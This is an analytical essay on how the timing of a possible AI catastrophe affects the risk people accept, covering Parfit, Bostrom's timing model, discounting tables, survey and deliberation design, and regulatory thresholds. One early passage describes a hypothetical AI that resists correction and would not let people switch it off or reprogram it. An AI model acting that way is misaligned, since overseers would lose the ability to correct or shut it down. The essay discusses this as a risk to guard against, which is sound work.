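Someone may have good reason to refuse an AI system with a 1% chance of killing most people in three years but accept one with the same chance of doing so in forty. She might think forty years is long enough to find a remedy, or that nobody can forecast so far ahead. She might value the decades of benefits before the catastrophe, or expect most people alive now to have died of something else by then. Or she might think that later deaths matter less. Only this last reason involves pure time preference. All five depend on premises that may be false.

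### Time to find a remedy

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) discusses the hope for a remedy to radiation from nuclear waste. People would have no adequate defence if radiation escaped next year, but an escape in 400 years might be much less likely to kill people, because somebody might have invented a countermeasure or a medical treatment by then.

This argument works only if people start looking for a remedy early enough to find it before the harm occurs, and can still apply it then. Suppose a remedy for the forty-year system would take 30 years of work. If governments wait until the catastrophe is 20 years away because it doesn't seem urgent, they will finish ten years too late, and the forty-year system will be as dangerous as the three-year one. The argument fails if people accept the system because there is time to fix it, and nobody starts fixing it for the same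 reason.

Some years of preparation also reduce risk more than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built a powerful system but before they deploy it, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, research reduces the risk by 5% a year before the system exists. Once it exists, the rate is 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year. On these figures, a 16-month pause with the finished system would reduce the risk more than 12 years of earlier work would. The rates are guesses, but if the pattern is right, a distant deployment date is less reassuring than it sounds unless developers also pause before deploying the finished system.

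With a long lag, people would have to apply the remedy to a system already in use. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers an AI that resists correction and whose goals suit humanity at first but not later. If such an AI already controlled important decisions, it would not let people switch it off or reprogram it. They would be unable to repair the fault even if a forty-year lag gave them time to discover it.

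### Doubt about the forecast

Parfit distinguishes doubting a prediction about the distant future from thinking the predicted event would matter less. A respondent who discounts a distant risk out of doubt may count that doubt twice. Suppose forecasters think a system has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that there is a 10% chance nobody will correct such a flaw within forty years. They multiply the two and publish a risk of 1%. A respondent who thinks "somebody will probably fix it" and lowers the 1% to 0.1% has counted the chance of repair twice. The same adjustment would have been right if the forecasters had published only the 10% chance of a flaw. A respondent who sees only the final number can't tell whether it already includes the chance of repair.

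Doubting the stated probability can also raise a respondent's estimate of the risk. If she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, the average is 2.55%, which is more than the 1% in the question. The date may also be wrong, so a catastrophe that forecasters expect in forty years could come in ten. Parfit points out that many predictions are more likely to be true of the distant future than of the near future. For example, a waste container is more likely to have leaked after a thousand years than after ten. If the respondent distrusts the pollster's numbers, she should distrust them in the three-year version as well.

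### Benefits and deaths in the meantime

Even someone who doesn't discount the future has a good reason to prefer a long lag, though not a late arrival, because a long lag allows decades of benefits before the catastrophe. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who lose most. If the catastrophe comes in 2067, a child born in 2060 will have the benefits for seven years and lose everything after that.

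A respondent who is 60 in 2027 might add that she will probably be dead by 2067 anyway. In *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs*, Cropper and Portney (1990) show how much this can matter, using the example of asbestos, which causes cancer decades after exposure. They take a 40-year-old man whose exposure would start to endanger his life only at 60. He would have fewer years left to lose by then, so protecting him is worth 70% as much as protecting him from an equal risk of dying at 40. Discounting at 5% a year for the 20-year wait reduces this to 26%. A researcher who attributed the whole drop to impatience would be wrong, because the fall to 70% comes from his having fewer years left to lose.

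This argument covers only people who are already alive. In the simple model in Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a purely selfish person discounts the future at a yearly rate of m + M, where m is her own chance of dying in a year and M is the chance that humanity goes extinct. If m is 2.5%, she has a 36% chance of surviving the next forty years, so she gives a catastrophe forty years from now 36% of the weight of one today. A family or nation in which births replace deaths should discount only at M, because a later catastrophe would kill just as many people.

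M is probably small if it covers only causes other than AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which imply that such causes have about a 7% chance of ending humanity by 2100. That risk would reduce the weight of an AI catastrophe forty years away by less than 4%. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become more impatient, which gives them less incentive to invest in preventing it.

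A respondent also can't consistently accept the system both because it will cure ageing and because she will have died of old age before it fails. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. About 97% of the people alive at deployment would then still be alive forty years later.

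### Whether later deaths matter less

Mogensen notes that moral philosophers broadly agree the rate of pure time preference should be zero. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, the value of people's happiness can't depend on when they live. In 1928 the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination.

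Parfit compared time with space. Our families and fellow citizens mostly live nearer to us than strangers do, but nobody thinks a death matters some percentage less for each yard away it happens. In 1992 he and the economist Tyler Cowen imagined a 21-year-old who learns that she must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a constant discount rate of even 1% a year, her death would have counted for almost nothing in Cleopatra's time.

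Parfit also argued that people often discount for other reasons and mistake these for time preference. Later generations may be richer, so a given sum of money will help them less. The standard economic formula, named after Ramsey, keeps this reason apart from pure time preference:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, δ (delta) is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In a survey of the debate, the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats the arguments about δ and η separately. With δ at zero, η at 1.5 and growth at 2%, a government would discount consumption at 3% a year while giving every generation's welfare equal weight. But this doesn't justify discounting deaths, because being richer doesn't make dying a smaller loss.

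A distant date can also be a good reason to accept a risk because money invested now can grow and later compensate the victims. Cropper and Portney think it is hard to avoid discounting the monetary value of future lives if capital earns a return, the money has other uses and payments can make up for a higher risk of death. Extinction fails to meet the last condition because it leaves nobody to compensate.

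The best-known defence of pure time preference rests on special obligations. If parents may put their own children before strangers, perhaps each generation may put its children before its more distant descendants. Mogensen recounts that Nicholas Stern, the economist who led a British government review of climate change, called this the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction", where δ is the rate of pure time preference.

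Parfit objected that such a discount should level off, because it's hard to see why the sixteenth generation should matter less than the fifteenth. He also objected to applying it to grave harms. For example, a government that expected its nuclear tests to kill several people could not justify moving the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, replies to both objections. He finds other limitations in the argument, but thinks they largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole world, as climate policy does. A decision to build an AI system that could kill most of humanity seems to be of this kind. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, likewise argue from special duties, equality and other considerations that moral concern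 for future wellbeing should decline over time.

Even if these replies succeed, they hardly justify accepting the forty-year system. Everyone over forty in 2067 is alive in 2027, and many of the rest will be respondents' own children and grandchildren. Special obligations would matter more for a catastrophe in 400 years.

A person may have more freedom to discount her own future than that of later generations. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) argues that if morality aims to satisfy people's preferences, someone's wish to have good things sooner counts like any other. This argument doesn't apply to choices between generations, because some people gain while others lose. A person may therefore discount her own death in 2067, but she needs some other reason to discount her grandchildren's deaths.

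### Two calculations about AI

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, they could have 1,400. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when:

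(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. The 1% risk from the pollster's system is well below both limits.

Bostrom also considers a pure time preference of 3% a year, which lowers the highest acceptable risk in the same choice from 97% to about 44%. Time preference makes people accept less risk here because the catastrophe would come at launch, while most of the benefits lie centuries ahead. It also makes age matter. Assuming a constant yearly risk of death, someone with ten years left to live would accept a risk of up to 76%, and someone with 60 years left only 34%.

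He then asks how long developers should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. About 2.5% of existing people die in each year of waiting, so delay is worthwhile only if it makes the launch considerably safer. Developers should launch a system with a 1% risk at once, even if another year of research would halve that risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with a 3% discount rate. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

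By the same count of life-years, the person-affecting view implies that existing people should accept even certain extinction if it comes more than about 41 years after deployment, because they would live slightly longer on average than they would without AI.

Commenters on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and humanity to survive. One added that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he would not necessarily endorse overall. He also thinks that concern for children, which favours delay, may roughly cancel out concern for ageing parents, which favours speed. This addresses the objection about families better than the one about humanity's survival.

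*The Economics of p(doom)* considers a planner who cares about humanity's welfare indefinitely but gives less weight to welfare further in the future. In its main example, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts welfare at 3%. Extra wealth adds less and less to welfare, which can never rise above a fixed ceiling. This planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took control. The highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28%, compared with 97% in Bostrom's calculation. The planner has much less to gain from AI because humanity would survive and keep getting richer without it, whereas in Bostrom's calculation everyone now alive would soon die without it.

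The table shows how the discount rate changes the results. The payments are the share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger. They are calculated for the case where welfare has no ceiling, which makes AI more attractive. The last two columns apply the main example's method to a catastrophe three or forty years after deployment.

| Yearly discount rate | Payment to avoid certain extinction in 100 years | Payment to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable risk, 3-year lag | Highest acceptable risk, 40-year lag |
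| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | almost 100% | 98% | 0.22% | 0.32% |
| 3% | 92% | 87.5% | 0.31% | 0.93% |
| 5% | 27% | 81% | 0.32% | 2.0% |

The discount rate matters far more for the later catastrophe because an outcome 100 years away keeps 37% of its weight at 1% a year but only 0.7% at 5%. The two payment columns also differ in probability. For a 10% chance of extinction in 100 years, the payments would be about 93%, 22% and 3%, which differ even more from the payments for the immediate risk.

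Moving the catastrophe from three years away to forty raises the acceptable risk by less than half at a discount rate of 1%, but sixfold at 5%. The planner would refuse the pollster's 1% system at all three rates if the lag were three years, and would accept it only at the 5% rate if the lag were forty. Two people who agree about the danger and the benefits could therefore disagree about the forty-year system just because they use different discount rates.

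*The Economics of p(doom)* says the discount rate in this model may reflect short-sightedness or the fear of dying first, not only pure time preference. Parfit objected to using a single rate in this way because it hides several reasons that people should judge separately.

### Error and judgment

A respondent who accepts more risk at the later date has made an error if her reason depends on a false belief or conflicts with something else she believes. If her reason depends on whose interests should count, she has made a moral judgment. Other people may reject that judgment, but they can't refute it with the facts in the question.

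| Her reason | When it would be an error | What a survey would need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody will fix it | The stated risk already allows for repair, or the work would start too late | The probability she has in mind at each date, and whether it includes repair |
| The forecast is unreliable | She distrusts only the later forecast, although both rest on the same evidence | How far she believes each version of the question |
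| There will be decades of benefits | The benefits start no earlier before the harm than in the other version | When she thinks the benefits begin |
| Most of us will be dead | She also wants future people to count fully | Whose deaths she is considering |
| Later deaths matter less | Philosophers disagree | Whether she still thinks so when the probability, benefits and victims' lost years are equal |

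Philosophers also disagree about whether preference reversals are errors. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes three positions. Some people think it is always irrational to care more about the near future. Others, including many social scientists, allow it as long as a person's preferences stay consistent over time. A third group allows inconsistent preferences too, and the article argues that anyone who permits a bias towards the near future should join them. So a person who opposes a system 20 years before deployment but favours it on the day isn't clearly irrational, unless she has changed her estimate of the danger for no reason.

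Ignoring the date can also be an error. Suppose a respondent says she cares only about how long people now alive will live, but gives the same answer whether the catastrophe would come in three years or forty. She has overlooked up to 37 years of life for billions of people. Someone who thinks no company may gamble with humanity, whatever the date, has not made this error.

If a survey ruled out every error and most people still gave later deaths less weight, it would show that the public really has this preference, but not that the preference is justified. Parfit points out that a majority who cared nothing about the innocent victims of an aggressive war would not be right just because they were the majority. Whether a democratic government should follow the majority's view anyway is a separate question.

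## How to ask the public about AI timelines and tolerable risk

A pollster who asks how much AI risk people would tolerate has to say over what period. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant 0.5% a year, it is 4.9% over ten years (1 − 0.995^10) and 22% over fifty. Someone who accepts this risk could truthfully answer 0.5%, 4.9% or 22%.

The same percentage implies a different yearly risk depending on the period it covers. Suppose that at the start of 2027 most people would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2035. Spread evenly over nine years, that is about 0.11% a year. A 1% chance by the end of 2100 is about 0.014% a year, roughly an eighth as much. A government that turned the 2035 answer into a yearly limit and kept it through 2100 would allow a total risk of about 8%.

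Safety regulators avoid this problem by stating risks over a fixed period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the limits for British nuclear plants, where a risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A 1% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 1.4 in 10,000 a year. A poll respondent who tolerates that 1% may sound cautious, but would be accepting a higher yearly risk of most of humanity dying than the British limit allows for a single death from a nuclear plant.

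These conversions assume that the danger is the same every year. If nearly all the danger comes in the first few years after deployment, extending the window from 2035 to 2100 adds little risk. A pollster asking about one system can avoid this assumption by giving the total chance that it ever causes a catastrophe and, separately, the date of the harm.

### Yearly and cumulative risk

People may react differently to the same risk when it is described over a longer period. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, a late 1970s study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, described the dangers of driving to 79 people, mostly students. One group read that the chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 3.5 million on a single trip. The other read that it was about 1% over 40,000 trips, or about fifty years of driving. In the first group, 10% thought the information would change how often they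 wore a seat belt, while 39% of the second group expected to wear one more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

However, the experimenters also told the first group that seat belts weren't necessary and the second that they were important. These arguments must account for some of the difference, but the study can't show how much.

Experiments on how to describe flood risk have had mixed results. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people perceived more danger when they read about flood risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over one year. But when Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand*, restated a low flood probability as a cumulative one, demand for insurance did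 not change significantly on average. The cumulative wording, especially with visual aids, tended to raise demand among younger homeowners and lower it among older ones.

A pollster can't leave respondents to work out cumulative risk themselves. *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (De La Maza, Davis and colleagues, 2019) found that one group of participants severely underestimated how flood risk accumulates, while another moderately overestimated it. Telling participants the cumulative risk improved both their estimates and their insurance choices.

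In online experiments described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, more people bought hypothetical flood insurance when they saw the cumulative risk over many years. The researchers acknowledge that this is unlikely to work unless the cumulative probability is large enough to get people's attention. One experiment varied the probability and the period separately. When the stated chance of a flood was 1%, people were about as likely to buy insurance whether that was the chance over ten years or over 200, although the yearly risk was 20 times higher over ten years. Each group had only about 230 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Still, it suggests that many respondents would treat "1% by 2035" and "1% by 2100" as the same risk.

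People also ignore small probabilities of ruin. Slovic and colleagues describe a farm management game in which only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing the farm. When they instead faced a 25% chance of a much smaller loss, with the same expected cost, 73% insured. If a majority of the public accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of AI catastrophe, some of them may be treating it as zero.

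### Preferences that people form while answering

Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering a question, rather than report one they already had. He and Sarah Lichtenstein collected much of the evidence in a 2006 book, *The Construction of Preference*. In the classic example, many people choose a bet with good odds (the P-bet) over one with a large prize (the $-bet), yet the same people often set a higher minimum selling price for the $-bet. This is probably because setting a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize.

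Few people are likely to have a settled view on what chance of extinction they would accept, so their answers probably depend heavily on how the question is asked, as people's answers did when Frederick asked about saving lives in seven ways. But if most people refuse a risk under several reasonable wordings, a pollster can still be fairly confident that they oppose it. If the majority view changes with the wording, she should report that instead of choosing one result.

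Economists who survey people about the value of nature have developed checks for this problem, including the scope test, which shows whether answers change with the amount at stake. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. These figures can't be used to put a price on a bird, though they may measure how much people like the idea of saving birds.

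A survey about AI should pass a similar test. More people should accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe than a 1-in-100 chance. The researcher should show the two numbers to different people, because anyone who sees both may adjust their answers to look consistent. Someone who would refuse at any probability may be objecting on principle. But if as many people accept the 1-in-100 chance as the 1-in-10,000 chance, the survey has not measured how much risk people will tolerate.

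### An experiment on timing

The following experiment would measure how timing affects acceptance of an AI catastrophe. It describes an imaginary AI system and varies four things independently:

- Deployment is in 2028 or 2047.
- The harm comes three or forty years after deployment.
- The first stated chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.
- The benefit is either cheaper medicines or cures for most cancers.

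The four features combine to make 16 versions, and each respondent reads one at random. Half the sample reads about a three-year lag and half about a forty-year lag. The other three features are balanced between the halves, so if the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the lag.

Varying arrival time and lag separately also makes it possible to tell theories apart. Take the hyperbolic discounter from the earlier examples, with k at 0.25, a benefit worth 10 and a possible loss worth 3,000. Asked at the start of 2027, she would accept at most these risks:

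| Deployment | Harm three years later | Harm forty years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 0.53% | 3.0% |
| 2047 | 0.38% | 0.89% |

A respondent who discounts benefits and harms exponentially at the same rate would give the same answer in both rows. A respondent who expects engineers to use the extra 19 years to make the system safer would accept more risk in the second row than in the first, even though the question is supposed to rule out that expectation.

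A longer lag before the catastrophe also gives people more time to enjoy the benefits. A researcher measuring the overall effect of a later catastrophe doesn't need to control for this, because real systems would have the same feature. But to test whether people care less about later deaths, she needs an extra version in which the benefits end after three years, regardless of when the harm comes. Even then, people alive today would live longer if the catastrophe came later.

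The survey should give the date as a premise. Menon and Zhang presented their dates as expert forecasts, and participants' own expectations hardly moved. A question that begins with "suppose" doesn't require respondents to believe a forecast. One version might read:

> "Suppose a company will finish a new AI system in 2028, and people will begin using it that year. It will provide cures for most cancers. There is a 1 in 100 chance that it will kill most people in the world in 2068. This number already allows for all attempts to repair the system or switch it off. Should the government let the company put it into use?"

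The researcher next looks for the highest probability each person would accept. She could use seven levels, each a tenth of the one before, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. If a respondent says yes to one level, the next question gives a higher risk, and if he says no, a lower one. If the first question uses the middle level, 1 in 10,000, three answers are enough to place his limit between two neighbouring levels or beyond either end of the scale. If it uses 1 in 100, he needs to give at most four.

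People may take the first number as a hint about what is reasonable. If those who start at 1 in 100 end up with much higher limits than those who start at the other number, the researcher knows that the procedure is influencing their answers. She should also analyse the first answers on their own, since no earlier question about the system could have affected them.

The pollster should then ask whether the government should allow the system if it had no chance of causing a catastrophe. Anyone who still says no is objecting to something else, such as unemployment or the power of AI companies. Recording that person's tolerable risk as zero would make the public seem more afraid of extinction than it is.

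After that come the reasons, first in the respondent's own words and only then from a list, so that the list doesn't suggest them. Everyone should get these questions, including people who accept the system, because they may doubt the scenario too. A few further questions would check what people assumed:

- "When you answered, how likely did you really think the catastrophe was?"
- "When did you think people would start to benefit from the system?"
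- "Did you think somebody would find a way to prevent the deaths?"
- "Whose deaths were you thinking about?"

The main analysis should include everyone, even those who rejected the premises, with the doubters' answers also reported separately. People may find a catastrophe in 2031 harder to believe than one in 2068, so excluding doubters could leave different kinds of people in the two groups and undo the random assignment.

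### How many people the experiment needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two halves of a sample, a researcher needs about this many people in total:

N = 4 × (2.8/d)²

Testing whether the effect of the lag depends on the arrival time takes four times as many people as testing the effect of the lag itself, if the difference between the two lag effects is also d, because the researcher has to compare four quarters of the sample instead of two halves.

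| d | People needed to detect an effect of the lag | People needed to test whether it depends on arrival time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.10 | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 0.06 | 8,700 | 34,800 |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is about five percentage points when around half the respondents say yes. A sample of roughly 3,100 is a sensible minimum for detecting it, but the researcher would need more people if some respondents didn't believe the stated lag. If a fifth of them ignored it, an effect of 0.10 among the others would shrink to 0.08 overall, and the required sample would rise to 4,900.

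A researcher could get more answers from fewer people with a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, in which each person compares several pairs of imaginary AI systems. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, describes software for such experiments that allows up to six features with two to four levels each, because more would quickly tire respondents. He also warns that people may attend to one or two features and ignore the rest.

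Many researchers choose the sample size for choice experiments using a rule of thumb from the market researcher Bryan Orme. By this rule, a study in which each person compares eight pairs of systems, with up to four levels per feature, needs only 125 people. That might be enough to detect a strong preference between products, but it would be far too few to detect a small effect of timing. Showing different dates side by side would also draw more attention to them than an ordinary poll would. A good compromise is to show everyone a single system first, as above, and then several pairs.

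### Three questions that polls run together

A survey can ask three separate questions: when people expect advanced AI, when they want it, and what risk they would accept at each date. Polls often ask the first question and something close to the second. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they supported slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI. Someone who supports a slowdown might want smarter-than-human AI in 2035 instead of 2030, or might want it delayed until 2100.

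A clearer set of questions about a defined system would be:

1. "In what year, if ever, do you expect people to start using this system?"
2. "If you could decide, in what year, if ever, would people start using it?"
3. "Suppose people start using it in 2030. What is the highest chance of a catastrophe you would accept?"
4. "Suppose instead that they start using it in 2050. What is the highest chance you would accept?"

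The last two are short versions. A full survey would find the answers through a series of choices and keep the lag and the benefit the same at both dates.

A poll about preferred dates can put people in the same group even if only some of them would accept more risk at a later date. Suppose two people expect the system in 2030 but want it in 2050. The first would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk at either date, and thinks developers need another twenty years to make the system that safe. The second, who is 70, expects no improvement in safety. He would accept a 1-in-100 risk in 2050 but only 1 in 10,000 in 2030, because he will probably have died by 2050.

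The questions about risk should come before those about timelines, because a person who has just said she expects the system in 2030 may find a 2050 date implausible. A researcher who puts the risk questions first for only half the sample can measure how much the order affects the answers.

### Polls, choice experiments, panels and deliberation

Single polls are quick and can reach a representative sample, but people answer within seconds and may agree with whatever they read. Making them choose between options can reduce this tendency to agree. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. A government can learn from this which policy is popular, but not how safe people think AI has to be.

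Choice experiments are better for measuring trade-offs. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to compare proposed AI regulations (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. It was smallest in India and China, and was not statistically significant in China.

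That experiment did not attach a probability to "safety", so a person who wanted a risk no higher than 1 in a million and another who would accept 1 in 100 could both have chosen it. The same method could be used to study tolerable risk if the word were replaced with a probability and a date.

Panels, which question the same people repeatedly, could show whether people change their minds as a date approaches. A researcher could ask people in 2027 about a system planned for 2032 and ask them again every year. This would test directly for the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts. But news in the meantime could also change people's answers, and so could answering the same questions every year. The panel should therefore add new members later, to show whether the repeated questioning had affected the original ones.

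The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put a core set of AI questions to about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026, and to about the same number in June and July. The few months between the surveys are too short to bring most dates noticeably closer.

A repeated survey also has to either keep its time window the same length or keep the same end date. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, has asked people since December 2022 to list events that could cause human extinction "within the next 100 years", so the end date moves with each survey. If the end date is fixed, the window gets shorter each time. If people accept a 1% risk by the end of 2035 when asked at the start of 2027, and still accept 1% when asked at the start of 2033, the yearly risk they accept has tripled.

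A deliberative poll gives people time to learn about a subject before they give their final answers. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, questions experts, discusses the subject in small groups and answers again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 poll in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards such as approving an agent's actions before it completed them. Acceptance therefore depended on control as well as danger, which a question about probability alone would not reveal. AI companies, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organise the forum, and outside academics and non-profits checked the briefing material.

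To find out what deliberation changes, researchers need a control group that answers the before and after questionnaires without taking part. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, an October 2025 poll about regulation, had 202 participants and 273 controls. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from about 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both times, but this change is hard to interpret without a control group.

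Citizens' assemblies are usually smaller and write their own recommendations. For the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered their survey, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers selected 40 of these volunteers through a weighted draw, which partly corrected for the volunteers being more educated and slightly less right-wing than the survey respondents. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. But the assembly organised its 20 proposals around the role of the state, education, work, labelling and responsible practices, and did not set a tolerable level of catastrophic risk, so an organiser who wants one would have to ask for it.

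An assembly of 40 also can't replace an experiment. If the organisers gave half the members an early date and half a late one, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. With the same split, the 503 people in the deliberative poll would have been enough to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations.

In 2017 South Korea had a panel of citizens deliberate on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among members who took a side, support for finishing them barely changed, from 57.0% before they received information to 59.2% after a three-day session. Many undecided members picked a side, and the government resumed construction.

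Language models can't yet replace such a panel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used simulated participants built from the records of real survey respondents. The simulations didn't reproduce the Korean panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single poll | Measuring opinion in a large population | Quick answers that depend on wording |
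| Choice experiment | Separating date, probability and benefit | People may ignore some features |
| Panel | Following opinions as a date approaches | News and repeated questioning also change answers |
| Deliberation | Finding out what people accept after learning more | Small or self-selected groups, and influence from organisers |

Deliberation should probably come first, so that ordinary people can point out confusing questions and missing reasons. The large experiment would come next, followed by a panel. Participants in a second deliberation could then consider the results.

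### Whether public answers should set official limits

One argument for using public answers is that somebody has to set a limit, and AI companies are badly placed to do it because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore argues that regulators should ideally define acceptable risk, with companies doing so only if regulators don't. Companies have rarely stated a numerical limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance because it described dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a weapon, without stating a numerical limit.

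Technical knowledge also can't determine how much risk is worth taking. Engineers may be able to estimate that a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but that estimate doesn't settle whether cures for cancer justify the risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for structured public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, partly because there is often no accident record from which to derive one. Its precedent is less democratic, though, because experts set the aviation industry's limit of one in a billion.

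Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that assemblies decide how much risk society should bear and later judge whether institutions respected that decision. Specialists would investigate technical incidents, and officials would respond to emergencies within limits that an assembly had already helped set. Lundgren and Tallberg add a practical reason to consult the public: people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences.

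The main objection is that the limit could depend on details of the survey. A campaigner wanting a strict limit could ask about the total risk by 2100, and a company wanting a loose one could ask about the risk per year. A risk of one in a thousand a year comes to about 7% by the end of the century, but it sounds smaller. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the related point that deliberative polls measure what the public would think if it were better informed, rather than what it thinks now, and that participants still choose from options somebody else has written.

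Opinions may also change too late. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences about AI regulation to change as people experience its effects, but after extinction nobody could tighten the limit on tolerable risk.

A national majority can't consent on behalf of everyone at risk. If 60% of Americans accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe, the other 40% would still face it, as would people in every other country and children too young to vote. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would include people from other countries, but it would still leave a minority exposed to a risk they had refused. An official limit should therefore be stricter than the median survey answer, though no survey can determine how much stricter.

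Setting different risk limits for different dates would also create a loophole. Suppose the public accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk if the harm would come after forty years, but only 1 in 10,000 if it would come after three. If regulators adopted both limits, a developer could get a riskier system approved by arguing that any harm would come decades later. Nobody could check that claim before deployment, so regulators would do better to apply the stricter limit unless they had strong independent evidence about the timing.

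A well-chosen limit is of little use if nobody can reliably estimate the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports using thresholds only to the extent that the estimates are reliable. If the public would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, but experts can't tell whether a system's risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the limit doesn't settle whether to approve it.

These objections count against turning a single poll result into law, but they don't justify ignoring the public. The British nuclear rules suggest a better way to use uncertain answers. They set one limit above which a risk is "unacceptable" and a lower one below which it is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, an operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For AI, regulators could prohibit any risk that most people reject under every reasonable wording and date. They could treat a risk as broadly acceptable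 only if most people accept it under every such wording and date and experts find no separate reason to refuse. If surveys gave 1 in 10,000 as the first limit and 1 in 10 million as the second, the public's answers would leave a thousandfold range of risk unsettled.
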